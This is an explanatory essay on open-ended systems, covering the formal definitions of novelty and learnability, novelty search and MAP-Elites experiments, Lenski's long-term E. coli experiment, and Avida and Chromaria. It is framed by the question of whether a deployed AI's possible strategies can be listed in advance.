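# Which Environments Generate Unbounded Novelty, and Whether Deployed AI Can Be Kept Out of Them

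## What does it mean for novelty to be unbounded?

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing new things. Biological evolution is the standard example, and human technology is another. Most programs that learn or evolve find a solution or get stuck, and then produce little that is new. The study of this difference began in artificial life, a field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software. Machine learning researchers took it up later, some of them because they think an AI better than people at most things would have to be open-ended.

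People who work on AI safety worry about the same property. They want to know what an AI system might do before a company deploys it, which is hard to predict if the system never stops inventing new strategies. They therefore need to know which features of a learner's environment keep new strategies coming, and whether developers can leave those features out of the setting where an AI system works. Answering either question clearly requires clear definitions of "new" and "endless."

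### Basic terms

A commuter who has just moved to a city and wants to get to work quickly is a *learner*, or *agent*, meaning something that acts and changes its behaviour in response to what happens. Her *environment* is everything she acts on and gets feedback from, including the other drivers as well as the streets and traffic lights. The *reward* is the score she is trying to raise, here the minutes saved. A *strategy*, or *policy*, is a rule for what to do in each situation she may meet, such as "take the tunnel if it is raining, otherwise the bridge". *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function that takes everything observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.

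The commuter can encounter novelty in two ways. The environment may supply it, as when the city opens a new road or other drivers discover her shortcut and clog it. Or she may seek it, by taking a different route each morning because she has not tried it yet. In a town whose streets never change, her new routes soon become too trivial to count as discoveries, such as driving round the block eleven times before crossing the bridge one day and twelve times the next.

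Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) make much the same complaint in *Open-endedness* about algorithms that search for novelty inside one maze, or among the gaits of one walking robot. Such algorithms stop finding anything new within days, because the problem holds only a narrow set of possibilities. The paper's contrasting example is the giraffe. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving, and their existence made a quite different solution, the giraffe, possible.

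### Novel and learnable

The definition that machine learning researchers now use most comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a paper by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind. Under this definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer exactly when that observer finds its successive artifacts both novel and learnable. An *artifact* is anything the system produces that an observer can examine, such as a strategy, a design, a text or a newly generated environment.

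The formal version needs only a few parts. The system produces artifacts one after another. The observer watches them and keeps a statistical model of what is coming. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. E stands for the average over whatever is random. The system is *novel* if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

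In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment t and pick any future artifact. Somewhere beyond it comes another that this frozen observer would find harder to predict. The system is *learnable* if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the target stays fixed and the observer watches for longer before guessing. Every extra artifact has to make the guess better.

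Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who stopped at Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, so the series of papers is novel. It is also learnable, because reading earlier papers helps the student predict later ones.

### How much surprise the formulas require

The simplest loss that meets both conditions is ℓ(t, T) = T − t, which rises as the target moves further off and falls as the observer sees more. A random walk produces this loss. Each minute, a walker tosses a coin and steps one metre left or right. The best guess about the walker's future position is the present one, and the expected squared error of that guess equals the number of steps remaining.

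The loss ℓ(t, T) = 1 − 1/2^(T−t) meets both conditions, since it always rises with T and always falls with t, but it never exceeds 1. The observer's loss is 1/2 on the next artifact, 3/4 on the one after it, and 7/8 on the one after that. A lamp that switches itself on or off with a probability of about 15% each minute produces this loss if the observer's squared errors are scaled so that a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of 1. The lamp is therefore open-ended according to the formulas, even though it has only two states.

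A third loss, 1/2^t − 1/2^T, arises for a walker whose average squared step length halves with each step, so that the walker gradually comes to rest.

| Loss ℓ(t, T) | Process | Loss on the next artifact | Loss on a very distant artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − t | walker with equal steps | always 1 | grows without limit |
| 1 − 1/2^(T−t) | lamp that flips at random | always 1/2 | approaches 1 |
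| 1/2^t − 1/2^T | walker with shrinking steps | 1/2^(t+1), fading to 0 | approaches 1/2^t, also fading to 0 |

With the lamp, only the increases in surprise get smaller, and the next state remains as hard to predict as ever. With the shrinking steps, the surprises themselves get smaller. After ten artifacts, no later artifact can surprise the observer by as much as a thousandth of a unit. Most people would say that this walker had reached a *plateau*, the point at which a system stops producing anything new of note, yet it still meets both conditions.

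So "unbounded" in this definition means only that whichever artifact the observer picks, a harder one follows. The surprises don't have to be large or stay above some minimum size, and the system doesn't even have to produce more than two different things.

Hughes and colleagues offer a second version of the definition that is stricter on this point, perhaps unintentionally. The observer compresses artifacts into strings of bits, and novelty means that the strings get longer. Because a string has a whole number of bits, a length that must always rise again eventually passes every limit, and each extra artifact the observer sees must shorten the string for every later one by at least one bit. The lamp does not qualify, since one bit is enough to record its state. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two versions are equivalent "under appropriate conditions", which would apparently have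 to exclude cases like the lamp. Another fix would be to require a minimum amount of surprise. Hughes and colleagues also mention subtracting an estimate of pure chance from the loss, which would exclude the lamp for any observer who knows how often it flips, provided that all future flips count as chance.

### Two televisions

Novelty must be learnable as well as surprising, because noise alone can produce endless surprise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the classic failure, in which a learner rewarded for its own prediction errors finds a television showing static and stays there, since static never becomes predictable. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reproduces this trap in a 30-by-30 grid where half the cells show 200 new random bits on every visit. The best possible guess is one half for each bit, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, about 7.07, however long the training lasts.

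Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, TV static is not novel. An observer can at first learn that every picture is equally likely. But all the pictures come from the same distribution, so a model frozen at time t predicts later pictures just as badly as earlier ones.

Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each with its own distribution of pictures. The viewer may well see something new at each switch, but this time learnability fails, because the old channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not lower the loss.

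The lamp differs only slightly from static, which has no memory. The lamp has a little, because its state in a minute's time depends on its state now, and that is enough for it to satisfy both formulas. The definition excludes pure noise, as intended, but it admits noise with a little memory.

### Who is watching, and for how long

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer, because the loss is the observer's. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended only for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs surprising and learns from them. A mouse might find each design new but could never grasp the principles, so for the mouse the system is not learnable. An alien who already knows far more about flight understands every design and finds none of them novel.

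Whether a real program is open-ended also depends on the observer. AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is open-ended for a strong human player. An average player eventually can no longer learn from it. An oracle that knows perfect play and predicts only how often each version of AlphaZero will beat it is never surprised.

The choice of loss also determines what counts as interesting. For example, a research student reading a paper attends to its method and ignores its font. Stanley and colleagues make a related point about bicycle gears, which look like an innovation only in a world with hills and people who want to climb them. The observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the artifacts and find novelty in its own inventions.

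Time matters as well. Hughes and colleagues call a system *infinitely* open-ended if it remains so over any length of time, and *finitely* open-ended if it remains so up to some horizon. Their example of the finite kind is AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month. (Read strictly, the novelty formula cannot hold up to a finite horizon, because the last artifact has no successor. A finite verdict has to mean something looser, such as surprise that keeps climbing until near the end.)

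The horizon may also depend on the observer. Someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles in a sensible order will find them novel and learnable until their memory is full. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will get little help from earlier reading when they reach the chain rule.

### A definition without learnability

Sigaud and colleagues use a weaker definition. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, the process will generate a *token* at some later time that is new from that observer's perspective. A token may be an organism, a goal or a strategy. The process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct tokens, since each new token is eventually followed by another.

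A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. The lamp meets the formulas of Hughes and colleagues but fails the definition used here, because it produces no new tokens after the first two. Static fails the formulas, but if an observer counted every unfamiliar picture as new, it would pass the definition used here for as long as anybody could watch, since a 200-bit screen can show about 10^60 different pictures.

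This definition also admits small surprises, as Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that keeps setting itself higher target speeds, gradually approaching the fastest it can go, qualifies. So does a program whose goal is to count to N, for ever larger N. Sigaud and colleagues suggest either that observers insist on "substantially new" tokens or that the process be required to generate new *kinds* of goal as well as new goals of one kind. Either way, the observer still has to make the hard judgement of what counts as substantially new or as a new kind of goal.

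Neither definition requires the learner to get better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object to this in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, pointing out that a learner can generate novel and learnable strategies forever without learning anything that improves its performance. They propose instead to measure how much information about the environment a learner needs to achieve a given level of reward.

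### Can anyone measure it?

Artificial life researchers have tried to measure open-endedness since the 1990s. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the field largely agrees on the outward signs, chiefly a continuing supply of adaptive novelty and continuing growth in complexity, but agrees much less about what produces them. Channon has combined five methods of analysis into a test for these signs. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) reports that one measure of evolutionary activity grows without bound in a simulated world. De Pinho and Sinapayen had to choose what to count for this measure, and they chose the creatures' "genes".

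Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham think that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, because any measure rests on a model of what the system does. An open-ended system will sooner or later do something the model doesn't cover, and the measure will then fail to register the event that mattered. They still used measures in their study of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which molecules evolve defences against parasites, starting with general-purpose ones and then building special ones for particular innovations after seeing them. But they would rather put the effort into studying mechanisms. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) agrees with them, and adds that there is still no full consensus on a definition of open-endedness.

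Hughes and colleagues disagree. They argue that once the observer is fixed, open-endedness is an ordinary measurable claim that people can prove theorems about and test experimentally, for instance by measuring how well humans predict the system. Others have begun to apply the formulas to their own work. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates and includes an argument that the method satisfies the formulas.

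Both sides seem to be partly right. A fixed observer does make the question definite, but it registers only novelty that affects its loss, which is roughly what Stepney and Hickinbotham feared. The novelty condition also requires that a harder artifact always comes later, and no finite record can confirm or refute that, because one may still appear after any quiet stretch. Sigaud and colleagues concede that a proper test of their own definition would take forever. They suggest plotting the number of new goals over time and extrapolating. A curve that flattens towards a constant counts against open-endedness, and one that keeps rising, even logarithmically, counts in favour. This is sensible, but it assumes that the trend will last, and experiments can only test that up to a finite horizon.

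### From output to environment

All these definitions apply to what a system produces. They don't identify which features of the environment produced it, or whether the environment contributed at all. The coin-tossing walker and the lamp contain no learner. Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's levelling off to both the limited range of tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network. They rely on experiments that varied each of these, because the definition could not identify the cause. Sigaud and colleagues find the same split across the literature, where some authors treat openness as a property of the environment and others as a property of the agent.

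The definitions also do not settle what a safety engineer can know in advance. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition of Hughes and colleagues and argues that continual novelty makes it hard to list a system's failures beforehand. This is plausible for the systems the paper discusses, which are AI agents built on large language models. But it does not follow from the formulas, because the lamp satisfies them and anyone can write down everything it will ever do. An open-ended system also does not have to try everything. Researchers have found strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn, and extensive self-play had not taught the systems to guard against them.

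The property that matters for checking a system in advance is enumerability. A learner's situation is *enumerable* if someone can list, before the learner acts, the strategies open to it, or at least the kinds of outcome those strategies can cause. The list of outcomes may be short even when the list of strategies is endless. For example, the commuter can keep inventing new routes forever, but each morning she either arrives on time, arrives late or doesn't arrive.

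## Does searching for novelty make a fixed environment inexhaustible?

*Novelty search* is an algorithm whose only goal is to behave differently from before. A commuter who takes a new route every morning, whether or not it is faster, follows a crude version of it. Because the algorithm never settles on a solution, it looks like a good way to keep a fixed environment producing new behavior forever.

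Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and tested it more fully in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). Their program evolves small neural networks that control a simulated robot. It keeps a population of networks, copies the high scorers with random changes, and discards the low scorers. In an ordinary program of this kind, the score measures how close the robot came to its goal. Novelty search replaces only that score.

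### Scoring a behaviour

The researchers first decide how to describe a behaviour in numbers, known as its *descriptor*. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where it stops. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It then scores each new robot x by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μₖ, which may come from the archive or from the current population:

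ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Lehman and Stanley set k to 15, but a made-up example with k = 3 is easier to follow. Suppose that earlier robots stopped at (10, 11), (13, 10), (13, 14) and (3, 20). The goal is at (13, 3), and a wall blocks the first three robots from reaching it. Robot A joins those three behind the wall, stopping at (13, 11). Its three nearest neighbours are 1, 3 and 3 units away, so it scores the average, 7/3, or about 2.3. Robot B stops at (25, 19), where its nearest neighbours are 13, 15 and 17 units away, so it scores 15. Novelty search breeds from B. A search for the goal would breed from A, which is 8 units from the goal, while B is 20 units away.

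B's advantage doesn't last. In the 2008 experiments, a robot entered the archive if it scored above a threshold, initially 3, so B would get in and A would not. Once A has dropped out of the population, a second robot that stops exactly where B did has neighbours at distances 0, 13 and 15, and scores 9.3. A third scores 4.3 and a fourth scores 0, so robots have to stop somewhere else to keep scoring well.

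### Why aiming at the goal can fail

Lehman and Stanley compared the two kinds of search in simulated mazes, allowing up to 250,000 trials per run. They also gave the networks random scores in some runs, to check that novelty search was more than random search. The table gives the number of runs in which a robot reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Search for the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
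| Medium (40 runs each) | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard (40 runs each) | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed (100 runs each) | 5 | 2 | not tried |

Even in the medium maze, where both searches always succeeded, the search for the goal needed about 56,000 trials on average and novelty search about 18,000.

The hard maze has dead ends that run close to the goal. A robot that drives into one scores well, and most small changes to its network make the score worse. The real route leads through places much farther from the goal, so the program discards the robots that start along it. Lehman and Stanley call a problem like this *deceptive*. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and releases them only if you first push them together.

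The discarded robots were *stepping stones*, intermediate results that make a later one reachable without resembling it. Novelty search can't identify stepping stones either, but it keeps anything different enough from what came before, and in the hard maze that nearly always included the robots it needed.

The second experiment used a two-legged robot that had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. The descriptor recorded the robot's position once a second. Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for the search that rewarded distance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the other search covered 6.8 metres.

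Deception probably explains this gap too. An untrained robot falls over immediately, and rewarding distance favours the robot that falls the farthest, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way. Once the search has tried the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

Both tasks suit the method, and Lehman and Stanley warn readers against concluding that novelty search is simply "better". The experiments do show that a search can miss much of what an environment contains because of how it scores candidates, so an apparent plateau may be caused by the search rather than the environment.

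### The walls of the maze

Lehman and Stanley answer the objection that novelty search might wander forever through useless variations by arguing that a fixed environment permits only a limited number of behaviours. Their program can keep adding nodes and connections to its networks, so it never runs out of networks to try, but many of them leave the robot in the same corner. This is a good answer, but it also means that the method works well partly because the supply of behaviours is limited.

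In a maze 100 units square, with k = 15 and the threshold fixed at 3, the archive can never hold more than 37,500 behaviours. The floor divides into 2,500 squares with sides of 2 units, and any two points in the same square are less than 3 units apart. Once the archive holds 15 robots that stopped in one square, any later robot that stops there has 15 neighbours less than 3 units away, so it scores below 3 and cannot enter. Each square can therefore add at most 15 behaviours, which gives 15 × 2,500 = 37,500.

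The actual program can keep adding to its archive because it lowers the threshold by 5% whenever 2,500 trials pass without a new entry. (It also archives one robot in a thousand at random.) After 45 such cuts in a row, it accepts differences about a tenth as large as at the start. The additions come to resemble the ever-shorter steps of the walker who gradually comes to rest. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the search can go on finding slightly different stopping places long after a robot has reached the goal, and that a human observer would find the results underwhelming.

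When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, robots could drive off into empty space and earn a high score by stopping somewhere new. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than goal-directed search, which solved it in 2 of 100. The robots had unlimited room for new stopping places, but finding them no longer required learning anything about the maze.

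### A grid of behaviours

Novelty search selects behaviours without regard to how well they perform. *Quality-diversity* search looks for behaviours that differ from each other and perform well. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, a widely used version of quality-diversity search.

Suppose an engineer wants fast robots of many shapes. She chooses features, such as height and weight, and divides the range of each into intervals. This gives a grid in which one cell might be for tall, light robots and another for short, heavy ones. A program generates some random designs, measures each one's height, weight and speed, and puts it in the matching cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, makes a changed copy of the design there, and tests the copy. The copy goes in its matching cell if that cell is empty or if the copy is faster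 than the design already there, which it replaces.

Stepping stones matter here as well. Mouret and Clune used MAP-Elites to evolve networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than three other methods, and its best networks beat those from a search that rewarded only performance. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four successful networks, they found that the lines of descent often passed through many regions of the grid. These results were preliminary, and they planned to redo them.

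The grid in this experiment had 512 × 512 cells, so the program could fill an empty cell at most 262,144 times. After that, it could only replace a cell's occupant with a better one. Each cell allows a limited number of replacements, because each network must score higher than the one it replaces, and the score, the percentage of 256 patterns classified correctly, can take only 257 values. The program could therefore make at most 262,144 × 257 additions to the grid, or about 67 million. Most grids have many cells that no design can fill, so the practical limit is lower.

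This limit applies to what the grid records, and the environment may hold more. If a robot that hops and a robot that rolls had the same height and weight, they would fall in the same cell, and the program would discard the slower one, however original it was.

### Can better descriptors remove the limit?

A natural reply is to change the descriptors during the search. Mouret and Clune split large cells into smaller ones as the search proceeds. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) describes a variant of MAP-Elites that shifts the boundaries between cells to suit the behaviours it has found, and another whose irregular cells make it practical to use more features. A program might also learn its descriptors from the behaviours it has already recorded, and so detect that some robots hop.

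Splitting cells or moving their boundaries adds no new kind of difference, since a grid of heights and weights still records only heights and weights. Splitting cells forever would allow endless new entries, but the entries would differ by less and less. A learned descriptor might pick up a difference that nobody thought to measure, but that difference has to exist before a program can learn to detect it.

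Lehman and Stanley's experiments with descriptors support this distinction. In one, they recorded a robot's position 200 times per trial instead of once, which expanded the descriptor from two numbers to 400. In another, they made the descriptor so coarse that the program could tell apart only four regions of the maze. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently, although some of the coarsest descriptors slowed it down. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs, presumably because the program could no longer distinguish robots in quite different parts of the maze. The descriptor affected whether the program found a route that already existed in the maze.

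### Bacteria in a constant flask

The limits of what a living thing can do with a flask of sugar and salts are less obvious than the limits of a maze. The best evidence comes from the long-term evolution experiment, in which Richard Lenski and his colleagues have grown twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for tens of thousands of generations. Every day they move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium of the same composition. They also freeze samples regularly so they can later revive the ancestors and compete them against their descendants.

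If a constant environment can be exhausted, the bacteria evolving in it should eventually stop improving. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes how Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this in 2013 by fitting two curves to data from the first 50,000 generations. In both curves, t is the number of generations and w is fitness, the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of the ancestor when the two compete in one flask.

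Hyperbolic curve: w = 1 + 0.7007 t/(t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbolic curve has a ceiling at about 1.70. The power law has none, although it rises ever more slowly.

| Generations | Fitness on the hyperbolic curve | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| No end | approaches 1.70 | grows without limit |

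The power law fitted better and made better forecasts. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted both curves to only the early data, the hyperbolic curve consistently underestimated later gains. Lenski and colleagues then tested the forecasts in more than 1,100 new competitions with bacteria from nine of the populations. The measured gain between generations 40,000 and 60,000 was 5.1%, while the hyperbolic curve had predicted 1.3% and the power law 3.9%.

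This is strong evidence against the hyperbolic curve, but it can't show that fitness has no limit. Over 60,000 generations, a different curve with a higher ceiling could look much like the power law. Growth under the power law is also extremely slow, since the number of generations has to increase almost 1,500-fold for fitness to double. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve by itself does little to distinguish between competing models of how mutations combine, so the curve is weak evidence about why the gains continue.

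The choice of fitness measure might also matter. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, simulated a population whose fitness levels off when measured per daily growth cycle but keeps rising when measured per generation. They then reanalysed the competition data from Lenski's experiment. The two measures gave different rankings of the twelve populations at almost every time point, but both showed the same long-term trend, so the continuing rise seems to be real.

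### Better at the old thing, or doing a new thing?

Whether these gains count as new strategies depends on how finely the observer distinguishes one strategy from another. By the strictest standard, even a slight change in how soon a cell starts to grow after each transfer is a new strategy. An observer who considers only what the bacteria live on would see them keep the same strategy for tens of thousands of generations and gradually get better at it.

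The power law's success counts against novelty in one respect. Hughes and colleagues' definition requires later artifacts to be harder to predict than earlier ones, but an observer who tracked only average fitness for 20,000 generations could have forecast the next 30,000 fairly well. Fitness is also relative. *The stagnation paradox* points out that a fitter strain need not grow faster than its ancestor when the two are in separate flasks, and the evolved populations in fact yield fewer cells than the ancestor under those conditions.

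One event in the experiment is much harder to dismiss. The medium contains citrate, which the ancestral bacteria could not use as food under these conditions. After about 31,500 generations, cells in one population began to live on it. National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old* describes this as the bacteria doing something new, after earlier changes had made them better at what they already did. The citrate-eaters soon dominated their flask and then diversified. No other population evolved this ability in the first 30 years.

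The citrate had been in the medium from the first day, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1950 recipe, in which extra citrate made penicillin more lethal to bacteria. Later laboratories kept the recipe although they rarely needed the extra citrate.

To find out why the change took so long, Leon and colleagues put a version of the crucial first mutation into the ancestor and into 23 strains from various stages of the experiment. It seemed to improve the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, although this is close to the smallest effect their method can detect. But early in the experiment, other mutations improved growth on glucose by more, and bacteria carrying them would have driven the first weak citrate-eaters extinct. The mutation then became harmful in some lineages, reducing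 fitness in 11 of the 23 strains, in five of them by more than 20%. Citrate-eating could take hold only in a lineage that had escaped or undone this damage, and only after progress on glucose had slowed enough for weak citrate-eaters to survive.

This is a close natural parallel to the hard maze. Selection for immediate growth kept favouring improvements on glucose, and the bacteria lost the stepping stone to a second food supply. A novelty search that compared bacteria by what they eat would have kept the first citrate-eaters, however slowly they grew, while one that compared bacteria by growth rate might well have missed them.

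Only what the experimenters put into the flask was constant. Each bacterium's environment also includes the other bacteria, and those kept changing. Lenski and colleagues used little glucose to keep interactions between strains weak, but some interactions developed anyway. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a constant supply of simple ingredients can support improvement for a very long time, but weaker evidence that a learner alone in an unchanging world can keep improving.

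### What the search can add

A search for novelty can reach things that a search for performance would miss. It can also reach them sooner, which matters when the alternative is to wait 31,500 generations. But it can only find what the learner and its environment make possible. If the 1950 recipe for the medium had left out citrate, no method of selecting bacteria could have produced a strain that lived on citrate in that medium.

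A learner's track record is a poor guide for listing its options in advance. A biologist who listed the foods available to these bacteria by watching them for 30,000 generations would have left out citrate, although the recipe for their growth medium would have shown that it was there.

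## What must a simulated world provide for evolution to keep innovating?

Artificial life researchers write small worlds in software and let creatures evolve in them. They then remove one feature and rerun evolution from the start to see what no longer appears, which biologists can't easily do with a living world.

### Programs that copy themselves

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world of short computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processor time. Ray gave them no other goal. His first program had 80 instructions. Its descendants included parasites, which had lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead, and hosts that resisted them. In *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami credits Tierra with proving that computer programs can evolve. After these early innovations, though, Tierra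 mostly produced variations on the same few ways of life.

Adami wanted a system he could experiment on, much as Lenski experiments on bacteria. He, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Avida's programs also copy themselves, but the researcher can list calculations that earn a program extra processor time. Some populations have evolved programs that perform every calculation on such a list, after which the list rewards no further innovation.

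### Innovation or drift?

Mutation never stops, so new programs keep appearing even in a world where nothing useful evolves. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised *evolutionary activity statistics* to distinguish continuing innovation from this random change, called drift. They reasoned that selection keeps what works, so a useful novelty should spread further and last longer than it would by chance.

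A researcher can estimate how much activity a species would accumulate by luck alone by running a *neutral shadow*, a copy of the world with natural selection switched off. Suppose a new species has 50 members for 40 time steps, for a total of 50 × 40 = 2,000 units of activity. If a comparable species in the shadow accumulates 300 units, the remaining 1,700 are a sign of adaptation. As long as the world keeps innovating, new species keep appearing that accumulate more activity than comparable species in the shadow. These successful new species stop appearing when innovation stalls, though old species may continue to accumulate activity.

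Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) found unbounded growth of adaptive activity in the fossil record, but not in Echo, a simulated ecosystem. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra did not show such growth either.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley built toy models that passed but were so underwhelming that he concluded the test must be missing something. Short runs can also mislead. Early studies of Swarm Chemistry, a world of moving particles, stopped after 30,000 time steps. *Seeking Open-Ended Evolution in Swarm Chemistry II* (2018) describes runs ten times as long, which suggest that the early studies may have captured only a temporary phase.

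### Paying for stepping stones

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex features evolve (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*, 2003). They rewarded programs for performing nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two rows of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The programs have only one built-in logic instruction, NAND, and EQU needs at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

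Each function multiplied a program's speed by a factor ranging from 2 for the easiest to 32 for EQU, so a program that performed all nine ran 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as fast as an equally long program that performed none. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations under these rewards, but in none of 50 when the researchers rewarded only EQU, even though those populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

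No particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues also ran ten populations in each of 36 worlds where one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward, and EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations. Some of the mutations leading to EQU reduced fitness. In one population that the researchers traced mutation by mutation, EQU appeared at step 111. The mutation at step 110 had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet when the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared.

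Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a fair answer about how complex features arise, but the experimenters supplied the steps by choosing nine functions to reward. From step 306 of the traced line onwards, the programs performed all nine, and no further function could bring them a reward.

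### Parasites instead of a ladder

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues removed the graded rewards. A program could sustain itself by performing any of the nine functions, and harder functions earned no bonus. They added parasites to half of the 100 populations. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared a function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. A host could escape by switching to a function the parasites around it did not perform.

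| Avida world | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| Nine functions, harder ones earn more | 23 of 50 |
| Same, but one or two simpler functions earn nothing | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU earns anything | 0 of 50 |
| Nine functions, no bonus for harder ones, no parasites | 0 of 50 |
| Nine functions, no bonus for harder ones, evolving parasites | 17 of 50 |

The parasites became generalists that typically performed four or five functions, including some that most hosts had abandoned. Hosts that returned to an old function were therefore still at risk of infection, so they couldn't escape by cycling indefinitely between two easy functions. The functions still free of parasites tended to be the harder ones.

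Zaman and colleagues then tested whether the parasites had to evolve in response to the hosts. In some runs, they froze the mix of parasites at its halfway state. In others, they replayed the parasite changes from an earlier run, regardless of what the new hosts did. Both treatments produced more complex hosts than a world without parasites, but less complex ones than live co-evolution did. A changing environment was therefore not enough to match the full effect, which required parasites that evolved in response to the hosts.

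Complexity still levelled off with parasites, though at a higher level. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that already performed EQU, average complexity fell and then settled at about the level reached by hosts with simple ancestors. No host could score higher than EQU, because the world still recognised only nine functions.

### Four conditions

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed that any world where evolution keeps innovating, Earth included, must meet four conditions:

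1. Creatures must pass a nontrivial test, the *minimal criterion*, before they can reproduce. Passing by a wide margin earns nothing extra.
2. New creatures must create new ways to pass it.
3. Creatures must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The way the world represents creatures must not cap their size or complexity.

A minimal criterion is a condition that individuals must meet to be eligible for selection. On Earth, an organism must survive long enough to copy itself. Lehman and Stanley brought the idea into computing to fix novelty search, which worked poorly when robots could leave the maze. They proposed selecting only from robots that stayed inside. A minimal criterion excludes trivial behaviour without ranking the rest, so it doesn't discard behaviours that look unpromising but could lead to later innovations.

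The argument for the second condition is that no human designer could write an endless series of tasks, so the creatures have to create new ones for each other, as trees did for giraffes. Soros and Stanley defend the third by arguing that anything that chose for the creatures would have to match each one to its best opportunity, and would need to know about opportunities that don't exist yet. The fourth leaves room for complexity to grow.

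Hughes and colleagues relate their own definition to this list, treating learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion and comparing rising novelty to the second and fourth conditions.

### Taking conditions out of Chromaria

Soros and Stanley built a world, Chromaria, to test their list of conditions. Its creatures are coloured blobs that roam a white floor with colourful borders. Each creature can try once to plant itself, and succeeds only if the colours of the ground resemble its own. Those that succeed stay there permanently and join a queue to reproduce. Their bodies then colour the ground, so a creature with new colours creates a place where others like it can plant. The creatures don't hunt or compete for places in the queue.

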